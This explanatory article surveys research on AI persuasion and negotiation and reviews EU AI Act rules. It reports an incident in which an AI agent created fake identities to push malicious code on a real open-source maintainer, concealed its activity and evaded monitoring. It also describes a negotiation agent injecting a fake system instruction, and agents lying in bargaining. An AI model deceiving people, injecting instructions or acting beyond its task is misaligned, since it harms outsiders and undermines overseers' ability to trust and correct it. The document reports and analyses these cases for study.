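Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI, saw which of their earlier conversations had worked and looked up what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance. After allowing for luck, the researchers estimated that none of the 275 persuaders in the first two experiments was as persuasive as the AI was on average.

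In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average, and people who talked to Claude gave 21.3p more.

That is a large difference, but giving away part of a small bonus is an easy decision, and the result may not carry over to a monthly donation. Text conversations also remove a canvasser's face and voice, though this may matter less than it seems, because other studies have found political messages only slightly more persuasive on video than in text. The canvassers and debaters were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade, so the experiments do not show whether an AI could persuade someone better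 than their sister or doctor could.

### Speed and facts

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half over each, while the AI models wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. With these limits, the AI was about as persuasive as the debaters, who were among the best in the world.

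The limits cut the number of checkable factual claims in an average conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. People who talked to the slower AI also rated its arguments about 12 points weaker and felt they had learned correspondingly less, while their sense of being understood fell by only about 7 points. These results suggest that the AI won mainly by supplying more information.

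Other explanations remain possible. Long, fast messages contain more facts than short, slow ones, but they may also have given people less time to think of objections. The rules also slowed the human persuaders, who could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of ready answers might do better.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to whether it had. Diplomacy players were similarly poor at spotting lies, but here many of the falsehoods may have been mistakes. Deliberate invention does not seem to give AI its advantage. In an earlier set of experiments, one model became no more persuasive when researchers told it to use fabricated information.

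### Does it help to know the person?

Those earlier experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), also tested how much a persuader gains from information about its target. They involved 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Some models received the person's initial opinion and their explanation of it. The researchers trained others on conversations together with the person's opinions and nine further details, such as age, gender and party. The table compares the benefit of this personalisation with that of other changes.

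| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.4 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Using a second model to choose the most persuasive replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Switching from an August 2024 to a March 2025 version of GPT-4o | 3.5 |

No method of personalisation added more than one point. The baseline for testing the instruction to use facts was a simple request to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to use deep canvassing or moral reframing did worse than that baseline. In deep canvassing, the persuader asks about a person's experiences and listens without judging. Moral reframing means arguing from the listener's own values. Both depend heavily on understanding the particular listener, so they should have done well if insight into individuals were the main source of AI's persuasiveness.

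When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the instruction to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

Some studies have found larger benefits from personalisation. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites one in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when given demographic information about the people it was talking to, though it also cites large studies that found little benefit. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes 2024 work by Sandra Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT matched messages to people's psychological profiles. People found these messages more persuasive than generic ones, and the messages had more effect on how much they were willing to pay or donate.

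In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals for donations beat generic ones in one experiment but not in another. Appeals personalised with the wrong information did worse in both, so a persuader who guesses wrongly about someone can do worse than one who doesn't guess. The benefit of personalisation may also depend on the subject. Tastes in products differ a great deal, while a good statistic about hospital waiting times might impress most people who are undecided about health policy.

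A model can also learn about a person from conversation, without a profile. All the models in the 2025 experiments could read what people wrote to them, and a conversation with a model was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Some of that gain may have come from answering each person's doubts, as o3 seemed to do in the policy game, and some from having more room for facts.

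The second model in the table had learned from more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn it chose the best of at least 12 candidate replies, whereas Cicero's filter had only removed the worst. For the open models, choosing replies this way added about 1.2 factual claims per conversation. The researchers estimated that each extra claim contributed about 0.3 points, so together they would explain less than half a point of the 2.3-point gain.

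Predicting the listener's reaction therefore seems to have helped in some other way. It may have helped the AI find replies that suited a particular person, or replies that would have persuaded almost anyone, and the experiments do not show which. Still, personalisation had a small effect while speed and facts had a large one, which suggests that AI's advantage over people in these experiments did not come mainly from understanding individual minds better.

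### Eight weeks of hints

The people in these studies had agreed to discuss an assigned topic for pay. Most people who use a chatbot want help with something else. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied what happens when a chatbot tries to persuade people while helping them.

The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version that secretly argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It raised the subject only when it fit the conversation, such as one about jobs. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

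The eight weeks of hints moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 1-point shift could have been chance, but the hints did produce a small, statistically significant shift in an average of three questions. The open conversation shifted that average about ten times as much.

The hints had little effect partly because there were few of them. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never saw it mentioned. More people would have missed it without the economic news and suggested questions that the researchers added after five weeks. But opinions did not move more among people whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings, although they had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those who gave it the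 fewest. The hints were also short, with about 54 words on basic income in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. That fits the evidence that AI persuades by supplying a lot of information.

People who received the hints were also somewhat more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that made the hints longer or more frequent would probably change more minds but annoy more customers.

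Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected opinions about it to be easy to move, so hints about abortion might have even less effect. But they told the chatbot to be restrained and did not train it specifically to persuade. The participants also knew they were in a study, which may have made them more alert than ordinary users.

A chatbot could be a powerful tool for a campaign that got voters to talk to it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign adverts. But an advert can reach people who don't want to discuss politics, while a chatbot usually has to wait for someone to start a conversation.

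The effects of even a persuasive conversation fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their 2026 experiments, AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a second donation about four and a half months after the first. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would keep opinions from drifting back.

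### Haggling with students

Presenting many facts should help less in bargaining, where the other side has its own interests and can walk away. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 with M.B.A. students who had just taken a negotiation course. In one exercise, a student selling a property to GPT-5 negotiated only the price. In another, the two negotiated a job offer with several terms. About 92% of the negotiations in each exercise ended in agreement.

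The researchers measured how the two sides divided the surplus, meaning the total gain from making a deal instead of walking away. Suppose the woman selling her car would accept $7,500 and the buyer would pay $9,000. The surplus is $1,500, and the price determines how much of it each side gets. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus in the property sale. A car buyer who got the same share would pay about $8,095, or $155 less than with an even split.

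GPT-5's advantage in the price-only negotiation was statistically significant, but the students were always the sellers, so part of it may have come from the buyer's position. In the job negotiation, where both sides played both roles, the students took 53.8% of the surplus and GPT-5 took 46.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The students had also just had a lesson on trading concessions across several issues. GPT-5 bargained about as well as trained students, and perhaps better when only the price was at stake. The students were not professional negotiators, but Zhu and colleagues cite research suggesting that trained students perform about as well as professionals.

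Insight into the other side seems to matter more in bargaining than in political argument. In a separate job negotiation, pairs of students achieved 87% of the maximum joint gain, and pairs of GPT-5 agents achieved 96%. To reach 96%, the agents had to find out which terms mattered most to each side, much like the best recruiters in Galinsky and colleagues' study.

Zhu and colleagues also gave the models a tool that tracked what the other side seemed to want and planned the next step. It raised the joint gain for Claude Opus 4.5 from 80% to 90% but barely changed GPT-5's. GPT-5 may already have been doing both without the tool. Because the tool also planned, Claude's improvement may not be due entirely to better inference.

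When AI models bargained with one another, those that lied more than their opponents tended to get a somewhat larger share. Several models lied much more often when price was the only issue. Another AI judged what counted as a lie, so the exact rates are uncertain.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), an older comparison, found no advantage over people for the language models it tested. In its trading games, groups of people and groups of GPT-4o agents achieved similar total gains, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Programs that used Bayesian statistics, which means updating explicit probabilities as new information arrives, beat all of them, so an AI can evidently bargain well without being fluent in language. These programs achieved 74–80% of the possible gains, compared with 54–69% for people and GPT-4o.

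### Therapists and tricksters

AI agents also bargain with one another on people's behalf. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held a competition for which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The agents conducted 180,098 negotiations over things such as the price of a chair, the rental terms for a flat and a job contract. No humans bargained, so the results show which approaches work between AI agents, not whether the agents outperform people.

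Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, but in negotiations with several issues they earned fewer points per deal than colder agents. Dominant agents claimed more in the deals they made but had more trouble reaching them. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "Therapist 2.0" that was told to build rapport and then use what it learned to "get every drop of value you can out of this deal". It did well at both reaching agreements and claiming value. A person could use the same tactic, and the person selling the widow a coffin may have done so.

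Another agent relied on a fake command, like the one that worked in the Diplomacy experiment. It sent opponents what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from their opening offer to their best and final one, and added that the answers "will not be visible to me, so be as honest as possible". Some opponents revealed their limits, so the agent didn't have to infer them from behaviour. It claimed a great deal of value, but its opponents rated it among the worst to deal with.

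In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then their agents negotiated without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals for real belongings, worth just over $4,000 in total. One agent inferred its owner's taste accurately enough to buy him a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

The company secretly ran three more versions of the market to compare a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, with a smaller one, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Both differences are more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku got $38 for it from the same buyer. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference once the researchers accounted for aggressive sellers'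 higher asking prices.

Other studies suggest that the advantage of a better agent varies. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2% more in retail negotiations. It also describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when its owner's budget was $500. In the supply-chain bargaining in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), more capable models tended to produce even splits instead of winning more for their own side. A company might therefore get no better price on its supplies by paying for a stronger model.

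People did not haggle for themselves in any of these markets, so it is unclear whether the employees would have done better without Claude. They were also colleagues trading small items with money from their employer, and most would have had little reason to fight over a few dollars. Even when the employees saw the results of all four markets, those with the weaker agent did not seem to realise that it had cost them money. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, employees gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

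## Which restraints on human strategists are weaker for an AI?

A skilled human negotiator has to sleep, live among people who remember how she treated them, and answer to a court if she commits fraud. Her conscience may hold her back, and the person across the table may see through her. Most of these restraints are weaker for an AI, although some of them were never very strong for people either.

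### Time and attention

A human strategist has limited time. A woman selling her car probably won't study one buyer for a week to get another $200, and she couldn't bargain with a thousand buyers. Computing costs limit an AI agent too, but a company can run another copy for each new customer.

Personal agents already reach millions of people. In October 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its agent, Muse, in a month and a half. If one in a hundred of them had Muse negotiate for them once a week, it would conduct about 100,000 negotiations a week, or five million a year.

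Salespeople differ from one another, so if an employer instructed a thousand of them to tell customers about rival buyers who didn't exist, some would refuse and one might call a newspaper. Copies of a single model tend to behave alike, so a model that is willing to tell the lie may tell it wherever the same situation comes up. But this similarity also makes the fault easier to correct than in a human sales force, because a developer can retrain the model and replace every copy.

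### The maintainer

An agent can also spend a lot of time on one person. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into an open-source project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given the model a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected and switched off Anthropic's cyber safeguards to find out the most the model could do.

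According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an AI agent researched the software's maintainers, submitted its code, and created several fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. It also complained to the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

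AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted limits, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) traces them to nine of the model's 43 runs.

The setup was partly to blame. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to think it could not succeed without going beyond its task, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. But it also went too far in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

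### Reputation and retaliation

Suppose a car dealer could gain $300 by inventing a rival buyer. If there is one chance in ten that word gets round and costs him $5,000 in later sales, he can expect to lose $500 from the lie and gain only $300. More generally, a lie pays when

gain > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

A strategist who can easily change identity has almost nothing to lose from being exposed. Human swindlers have always done this by moving to the next town, but an AI agent can do it without leaving the conversation. The agent in AISI's test used its fake identities to give itself a good reputation when it had none.

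An AI may also be less likely to be exposed, because buyers who deal with the same AI never meet and may not notice a bad bargain. Anthropic's employees with the weaker agent apparently did not notice theirs.

A large developer has far more to lose than a car dealer if people learn that its agents cheat, and this risk to its reputation may be a stronger restraint than any that applies to a private seller. But it depends on customers being able to connect the agent with the company, and a buyer who believes he has been writing to a human seller will blame that person instead.

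The threat of retaliation can restrain an AI even if it feels no fear. DeepMind's cheating agent, for example, kept nearly all its Diplomacy contracts when its opponents punished cheats. But the threat works only if the agent is still running when the punishment comes and its training or planning takes the punishment into account. An agent that sells one car and then shuts down meets neither condition. An angry buyer might still confront the agent's owner, who could then give it different instructions for the next sale.

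### Liability

A human seller who commits fraud can lose a lawsuit or go to prison. Nobody can sue or imprison a language model, so any legal penalty has to fall on the person or company behind it.

The law sometimes holds a company responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a British Columbia tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

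Moffatt won because the airline had been careless. Fraud is harder to prove because it generally requires someone to have made a false statement knowingly or recklessly. If the woman tells her agent only to get a good price, and it invents a rival buyer, she may not have known about the lie. The buyer could still argue that she or the developer was negligent, but he would first have to find out that the rival didn't exist, and then decide that $300 was worth a lawsuit. He would face the same decision with a human seller, but a company whose agents told the lie 100,000 times would have taken $30 million from people who each had little reason to sue.

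### Conscience

If an AI feels nothing, guilt and pity won't stop it from telling a useful lie, but developers can train it to refuse to lie or harm people. AISI's investigators tested how well such training had worked in the model that targeted the maintainer.

Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether it would have stopped if it had been better informed. A model on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its code and added up to 16 pieces of information, some of which stated outright that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of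 the internet so nobody could be harmed.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every trial, no matter how many of the 16 pieces of information the researchers added. But when they stopped and asked it directly, about four pieces were enough for it to answer more than half the time that the attack was outside its task and would harm a real person.

Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" restrained the model much more than information that attacking would hurt someone, although the model still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. That information should be enough to restrain a person with a working conscience.

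People also do things they know are wrong, and Mythos 5's excuses resembled those people make when they want something badly. For example, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer must be an AI, but a human who used such an assistant would have had the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all of them favoured the answer that the maintainer was simulated. They call this a form of motivated reasoning and suspect that the motive was to finish the task, though they lacked the training information that might have confirmed this.

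To find out how common the behaviour is, the researchers tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of trials and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Four models did so in 0.3% to 8% of trials, and two never did. When Mythos 5 held back, the reason was mostly a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account, whereas Claude Opus 5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside its task.

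Training can therefore restrain a model much as conscience restrains a person, but the strength of this restraint varies greatly between models from the same developer. The newer Mythos 5.1 attacked in only 0.3% of trials and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were being tested, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of trials. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better values and how much from recognising a test. The result for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because the model wrote in 89% of trials that its surroundings were fabricated.

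### Reading the negotiator in return

A person trying to work out what someone else wants gives away some of her own thoughts. A car buyer can watch the seller's face when he asks about the clutch, and he can ask himself what he would do in her place. But people overestimate how well this protects them. Players of the board game Diplomacy missed most of the lies they were told, and a practised liar may show nothing at all.

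A buyer's general knowledge of people probably helps him more with a human seller than with an AI. He knows that a seller wants a high price and that a salesman may be on commission, so he can allow for those motives. With an AI, he may not know who chose its goals, or even that it is an AI. Cicero's opponents didn't know they were playing against one. Asking an AI what it intends may not help either, since Mythos 5 could say that an attack would be wrong in circumstances where it went on to attack.

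The people who dealt with the agent in AISI's test had a better defence. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only on an isolated system. Neither had to work out who had written it or why. Similarly, a car buyer can pay a mechanic to inspect the clutch. But some claims are hard to check, such as a seller's claim that another buyer is coming at four o'clock.

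Developers and official testers are in a much better position than the buyer because they can replay a model's decisions and read its written reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues admit they had no clear way to verify that reasoning, but they could hardly have investigated the incident without it.

### Others who work at scale

Advertisers, con artists and governments influenced large numbers of people long before language models existed. Advertisers reach millions, but an ordinary advert can't answer a question, and journalists, competitors and regulators can see it. Outsiders can't inspect a private conversation with an AI. Telephone fraudsters do hold conversations, sometimes from offices with hundreds of callers, but they have to recruit and pay those callers, any of whom might go to the police.

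Even the fake-account trick has a human precedent. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to XZ Utils, a compression tool that many computers running Linux depend on. Other accounts, which were probably fake, complained that the maintainer was too slow and pressed him to accept help. Jia Tan became a trusted maintainer and in early 2024 added hidden code that would have let an intruder into many machines. An engineer at Microsoft found it after noticing that logins were taking half a second too long. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, but many security researchers suspect a government.

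Jia Tan was far better at this kind of deception than Mythos 5, whose fake accounts did not convince the maintainer. But Jia Tan's operation took more than two years, so whoever was behind it must have thought XZ Utils a valuable target. Mythos 5 tried something similar within days, as a by-product of an exercise unrelated to the software it attacked. The methods of AI manipulation are not new, but AI may reduce the time and effort they take, which would make more people worth deceiving.

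### Logs and tests

Companies can test an AI before they release it, record everything it writes and search those records on a scale that would be impossible with human staff. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million this flagged. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious.

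An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four incidents, which dated from January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August. Recorded misconduct can therefore go unnoticed unless someone knows what to look for.

Bad reasoning can also mislead an automated monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues report that a monitor at Anthropic would probably not have flagged an earlier incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. In AISI's own test, the agent's attempts to deceive people went unnoticed until unusual network traffic raised the alarm. AISI has since begun to introduce monitoring that can block such actions as they happen.

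The logs also don't belong to the buyer. A developer that wants honest agents can use them to find lies, but a company that profits from the lies has little reason to look. Someone who runs a freely available model on his own computer doesn't have to keep any records.

### An adviser for the buyer

The buyer could have his own AI. It could tell him what similar cars sell for, point out that mentioning a rival buyer is a common pressure tactic, and suggest that he ask for proof. It wouldn't get tired, so he would no longer be at a disadvantage in time and attention. Rich companies have always had professional negotiators but most of their customers have not, so this could be a real improvement for people who now bargain alone.

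An AI adviser can also be a target. In AISI's test, the agent sent some messages to try to get people's AI coding tools to run malicious code, and it planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to find. A fake system instruction also worked on some agents in Vaccaro and colleagues' negotiation contest. A human adviser would be unlikely to fall for such tricks. The protection also depends on how good the adviser is, and people who can afford only a weak one may not notice how much worse they do as a result.

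### Banned techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned some manipulation by AI systems since 2 February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, drawing on European Commission guidelines, explains that the ban applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The result must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

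The law covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those that aim to, so despite the word "purposefully", nobody has to have intended the harm. This closes much of the gap that an AI creates in the law of fraud. The law makes an exception if the effect is incidental and the company took suitable precautions. Nor does the ban cover a chatbot that merely gets its facts wrong, provided the company has warned users that it may.

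The requirement of significant harm excludes many cases. Losing $300 on a car, for example, would probably not be enough. But scale and cumulative effects also count under the guidelines, so a company would have a weaker defense if its agents deceived 100,000 buyers than if they deceived one. Emotional appeals remain legal if they are open and the information is accurate.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances. Grief is not on the list, so a companion chatbot that used a widow's grief to sell her a subscription would be banned only if it met the conditions of the Act's more general ban on manipulation, including significant harm.

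Ordinary consumer law would apply to a human funeral director who did the same, and it needs no special rule to cover an AI. But the test in the EU's main directive on unfair selling is usually how a practice would affect an average consumer. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that this test may not help much when an AI has written a message for one particular person.

According to *Chapter II*, a guide to the prohibitions, violations carry the Act's heaviest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

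### A duty to say what it is

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has instead required providers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says that people must learn this from the start of the first interaction. The only general exception is for cases where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, and the Commission wants this read narrowly. The EU delayed a separate duty to mark AI-generated content until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market, but it did not delay the duty to disclose AI in conversation.

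The duty to disclose that an AI is involved covers agents as well as chatbots. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* notes that the Commission's guidelines include agents that can deal with people while carrying out tasks such as scheduling appointments or handling correspondence. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* adds that an agent must also disclose whom it is acting for. This requirement comes from the guidelines rather than the law's text, and courts could disagree with it. But it may do more to restore the ordinary restraints than disclosing the AI alone, because a buyer cheated by an agent would know whose reputation to damage and whom to sue.

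The woman who uses an agent to sell her own car has no duty of this kind because the Act does not cover personal use, but the company that provides the agent does have one. The duty does not apply if the buyer also has an agent and the two agents settle everything between themselves, unless the chain of messages ends with one of them talking to a person.

Disclosure does not make an AI more honest. An agent could truthfully say that it was an AI acting for the seller and then invent a rival buyer. Disclosure may also make people distrust an honest AI, as may have happened with Cicero. The maximum fine for failing to disclose is €15 million or 3% of turnover, which is lower than the maximum for using banned techniques.

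### Measuring the ability in advance

Both of those rules apply to a system in use, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is meant to identify dangers earlier. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet the Act's requirements for the most capable models. Signatories must always assess four severe risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. On manipulation, the code covers models that could help distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, so a dishonest car sale would not count by itself.

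Developers have disagreed about whether their safety frameworks should cover persuasion. OpenAI removed it from the risks tracked by its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. It said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as investigating misuse and restricting the use of its products for political campaigning. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* as an ability that might require special precautions. By signing the EU code, OpenAI still agreed to assess the risk for models it offers in Europe.

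| Rule or policy | What it targets | What it would mean for the car sale |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Conduct that causes significant harm | Bans the invented buyer only if the harm is large enough |
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | The fact that an AI is involved | The agent must identify itself, even if it is honest |
| EU code of practice | Mainly the model's abilities and tendencies | Developers assess the model before anyone sells a car with it |
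| Google DeepMind's framework | The model's ability | The same, under the company's own standards |
| OpenAI's approach since April 2025 | Mainly the user's conduct | Depends on whether the use breaks the company's rules |

The evidence on persuasion gives OpenAI's position some support. The effects of AI conversations on political opinions mostly faded within months, and eight weeks of hints from a chatbot hardly changed anyone's mind. Persuasion is also useful in teaching and medicine, so a high score on a test of persuasive ability does not show that a model is dangerous. But rules for users work best when a user is the one misbehaving, and AISI had not asked Mythos 5 to deceive the maintainer.

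Testing ability alone would not have caught that problem either. Mythos 5 failed to persuade the maintainer, and a more persuasive model with stronger scruples would not have tried.
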